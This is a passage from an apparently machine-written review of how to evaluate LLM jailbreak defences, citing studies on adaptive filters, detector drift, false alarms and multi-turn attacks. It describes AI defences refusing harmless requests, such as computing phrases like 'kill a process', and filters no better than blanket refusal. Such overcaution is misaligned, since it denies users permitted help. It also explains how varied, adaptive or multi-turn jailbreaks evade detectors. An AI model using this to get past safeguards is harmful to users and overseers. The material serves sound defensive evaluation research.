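Here x and y are the lists of numbers that represent the two states. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The defence stores states from earlier attacks and harmless prompts. In its first stage, it gives each new prompt the label of the group it resembles more.

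*AdaptiveGuard* uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much prompts normally vary. For example, if familiar prompts average 10 on a single measurement, with a standard deviation of 2, a prompt that scores 16 is at a distance of 3. The filter flagged 95.5% of test prompts from ten kinds of jailbreak as unfamiliar. But the distance is from the filter's training prompts, not from template A.

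Judging these defences by the distances they use to make decisions would also be partly circular. If a defence missed an attack because the attack looked unfamiliar, that attack would also appear far away on the graph, so the defence would seem to generalise smoothly.

Testers can instead compare the methods behind the attacks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) found that combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks explained unseen attacks well, and better as the collection of skills grew. By this measure, an attack with entirely new wording could still be close to A. But the result depends on what testers count as a skill.

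Testers should choose at least two measures before they see any results. If a model resists attack A but not an accurate translation of A, it has probably learned the wording, since the translation uses the same method.

### Defences that update on observed attacks

Most experiments on updated defences cover only part of the curve. Results are encouraging for the nearest part, where the template stays the same and the harmful request changes. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* tested its rule-writing memory on one attack method at a time, in batches of 20 prompts. After the first batch, the attack success rate fell to near zero for all four methods. *AdaptiveGuard* reached its best performance against a new kind of attack after a median of only two updates, but the researchers measured this on 50 other prompts of the same kind.

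*Rapid Response*, an early study by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), gave several defences as little as one example of each attack strategy, along with imitations written by a language model. The best defence, a retrained filter, cut attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on unseen variants. A defence that searched for fixed text patterns did nearly as well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the variants, as expected of a defence that has memorised wording.

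How well a defence works also depends on how varied the attack's prompts are. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models. The attack with the highest average success rate, 87%, used hand-written templates and produced similar prompts each time. One existing filter cut its success rate to zero. Two attacks that produced more varied, natural prompts still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight of the study's defences deployed.

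New attacks keep appearing after a company deploys a defence. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of chatbot prompts from 2023. The collection contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. When the detector was not updated, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

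Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week, using its own earlier predictions as labels. It then missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, while the fixed version missed 4.2%, when both wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. This worked as well as having people label every new prompt.

But later prompts don't necessarily differ more from earlier ones. About three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates. The researchers sampled these according to votes on a website to simulate their changing popularity, so the same template could return for months with a different harmful request in it.

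The same detector did much worse against two families of automated attack that were not in the collection, catching only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

A second method from the same study caught 51% and 79% of them. It extracts the suspected template, inserts ten other harmful requests and checks whether a model answers them. It tests what a template does instead of how it looks, so new wording matters less. It still missed many attacks, often because it failed to separate the template from the request.

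*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning one attack family can make a detector worse at others. The detector compares a prompt's internal states with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. In one experiment, the researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling a particular attack family. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. This control plays the same role as the undisturbed fruit flies, because any replacement removes old examples.

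| Model | Target family detected, control | Target family detected, targeted examples | Other 11 families detected, control | Other 11 families detected, targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

In Llama 3 and Vicuna, the detector learned to detect the target family almost perfectly but lost six or seven percentage points on the others. In Mistral, it lost most of its protection against the other families and gained nothing. A test that tracked only the target family would have missed both losses. These figures measure whether the detector flagged an attack, not whether the attack would have produced a harmful answer.

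At least one result on unseen attack families is encouraging. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and their detector caught 99.9 to 100% of the attacks in the missing family, with no false alarms.

That may be real generalisation, since the four families share a narrow aim. But the researchers split one set of harmless prompts between training and testing. A detector that learned to recognise that set and flagged everything else could have got the same score. Testing on harmless prompts from a different source, especially ones that resemble the attacks, would help rule this out.

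*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that this kind of shortcut is common. Fomin trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A classifier based on Llama 3.1-8B had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same sources, but this fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets instead. Between 28 and 44% of the most important internal features were dataset-specific shortcuts, such as the formatting of emails in a collection of harmless messages. A classifier can therefore pass a test on unseen prompts partly by detecting which dataset they came from.

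### The cost in unnecessary refusals

A defence that learns from attacks may start refusing harmless requests that resemble them. In the self-evolving framework, the model refused 3.6% of safe test prompts when the memory was empty and 9.6% after it had stored rules for all four attack methods. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that unnecessary refusals don't increase as the memory grows. The extra refusals are a drawback for users whatever their cause. The researchers blame the component that classifies prompts, which mistook ordinary computing phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks.

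The choice of harmless prompts can also make false alarms look rarer than they are with real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set their detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, but the detector in the table above flagged 11.6 to 27.2% of those from real users, depending on the model. With Llama 2, it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks but flagged 23.6% of harmless user prompts. Resetting the threshold using real prompts reduced false alarms to 5.4% and the average share of attacks caught to 57.0%.

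Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high in practice. If 100 of every 100,000 messages are attacks, that rate flags 4,995 harmless messages to catch at most 100 attacks. A 0.1% rate, which Piet and colleagues used, flags about 100 harmless messages.

A defence sometimes reduces one type of error, false alarms or missed attacks, while increasing the other. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained two detectors on one dataset and tested them on others. With one training set, the new method had a false alarm rate of 33%, compared with 47% for the alternative, but it missed 26% of attacks, compared with 17%. The new method is better in this case only if the reduction in false alarms matters more than the additional missed attacks.

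Summary scores can hide blanket refusal altogether. The *AdaptiveGuard* researchers checked their updated filter on 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. They used F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags). When they retrained all of the filter's weights, it blocked every test attack and had an F1 of 80%. A filter that blocked all 954 prompts would have a precision of 67.1% and a recall of 100%. If the score treats unsafe prompts as the ones to detect, as is usual, its F1 would be:

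F1 = 2 × 0.671 × 1 / (0.671 + 1) ≈ 0.80

The fully retrained filter therefore did no better than blanket refusal would. The version the researchers recommend, which trains only a small number of added weights, did better, reaching 85%. Separate refusal rates for safe prompts and benign look-alikes would be much more informative, though.

### Why single-turn protection can fail in a conversation

A test that sends one message at a time can overstate protection in a conversation. An attacker can spread a harmful aim over many messages, none of which looks harmful to a filter that reads them separately. Even a model that reads the whole conversation may give fewer safe replies when it has to infer the aim, as Fu and colleagues found. More turns also give the attacker more chances, and the attacker can read each reply before writing the next message.

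*Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that training on varied combinations of attack skills made models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including multi-turn ones, while unnecessary refusals stayed low. But many results on updated defences don't cover conversations. Piet and colleagues deliberately excluded multi-turn attacks, and the researchers who developed the self-evolving framework left them for future work. For a multi-turn attack, the generalisation curve should use the distance between whole conversations, since the individual messages may look nothing like A.

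### Are held-out attacks enough?

A safety team could reasonably skip the dishabituation test and use only held-out attacks, which the defence has never seen. The team needs to protect users, and it can check that a defence does this without knowing why, just as a medical trial can show that a vaccine prevents infection before anyone fully understands how it works. If attacks from new families fail and harmless requests still get useful answers, the defence is working. Those useful answers also rule out a general breakdown and blanket refusal, which is much of what the habituation controls are for. A dishabituation test takes extra work, and its result is harder to interpret.

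This argument is strong, and mostly right for deciding whether a defence works today. The held-out attacks have to be genuinely new, as Fomin's results show. They should also include attacks adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, cited by Fomin, used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness. Tehabsim and colleagues and Piet and colleagues assumed attackers who did not adapt, so their figures probably overstate robustness against a determined attacker.

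But testing with held-out attacks measures protection without showing why it changed, and the reason affects how long the protection will last. Three products might have identical generalisation curves today, even if one stores its resistance in the conversation, another in its notes and a third in an external filter. Each would lose its protection under different conditions.

Finding the cause requires changing the suspected cause while keeping the attacks the same. The study of the self-evolving framework did this by preventing the memory from storing new rules, after which the same kind of attack kept succeeding. Similarly, Leng and colleagues found that their defence improved over ten rounds of attacks when it could update its memory, but its performance stayed essentially flat when it couldn't. Both comparisons are good evidence that stored information caused the improvement, which a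 low success rate on new attacks could not have shown.

Supporters of held-out attacks could reply that testers should vary the conditions as well as the attacks, by starting new conversations, clearing the memory or changing the subject before an attack. This would answer most of the objection, but it would also mean running several branches of the locker test, including the one for dishabituation.
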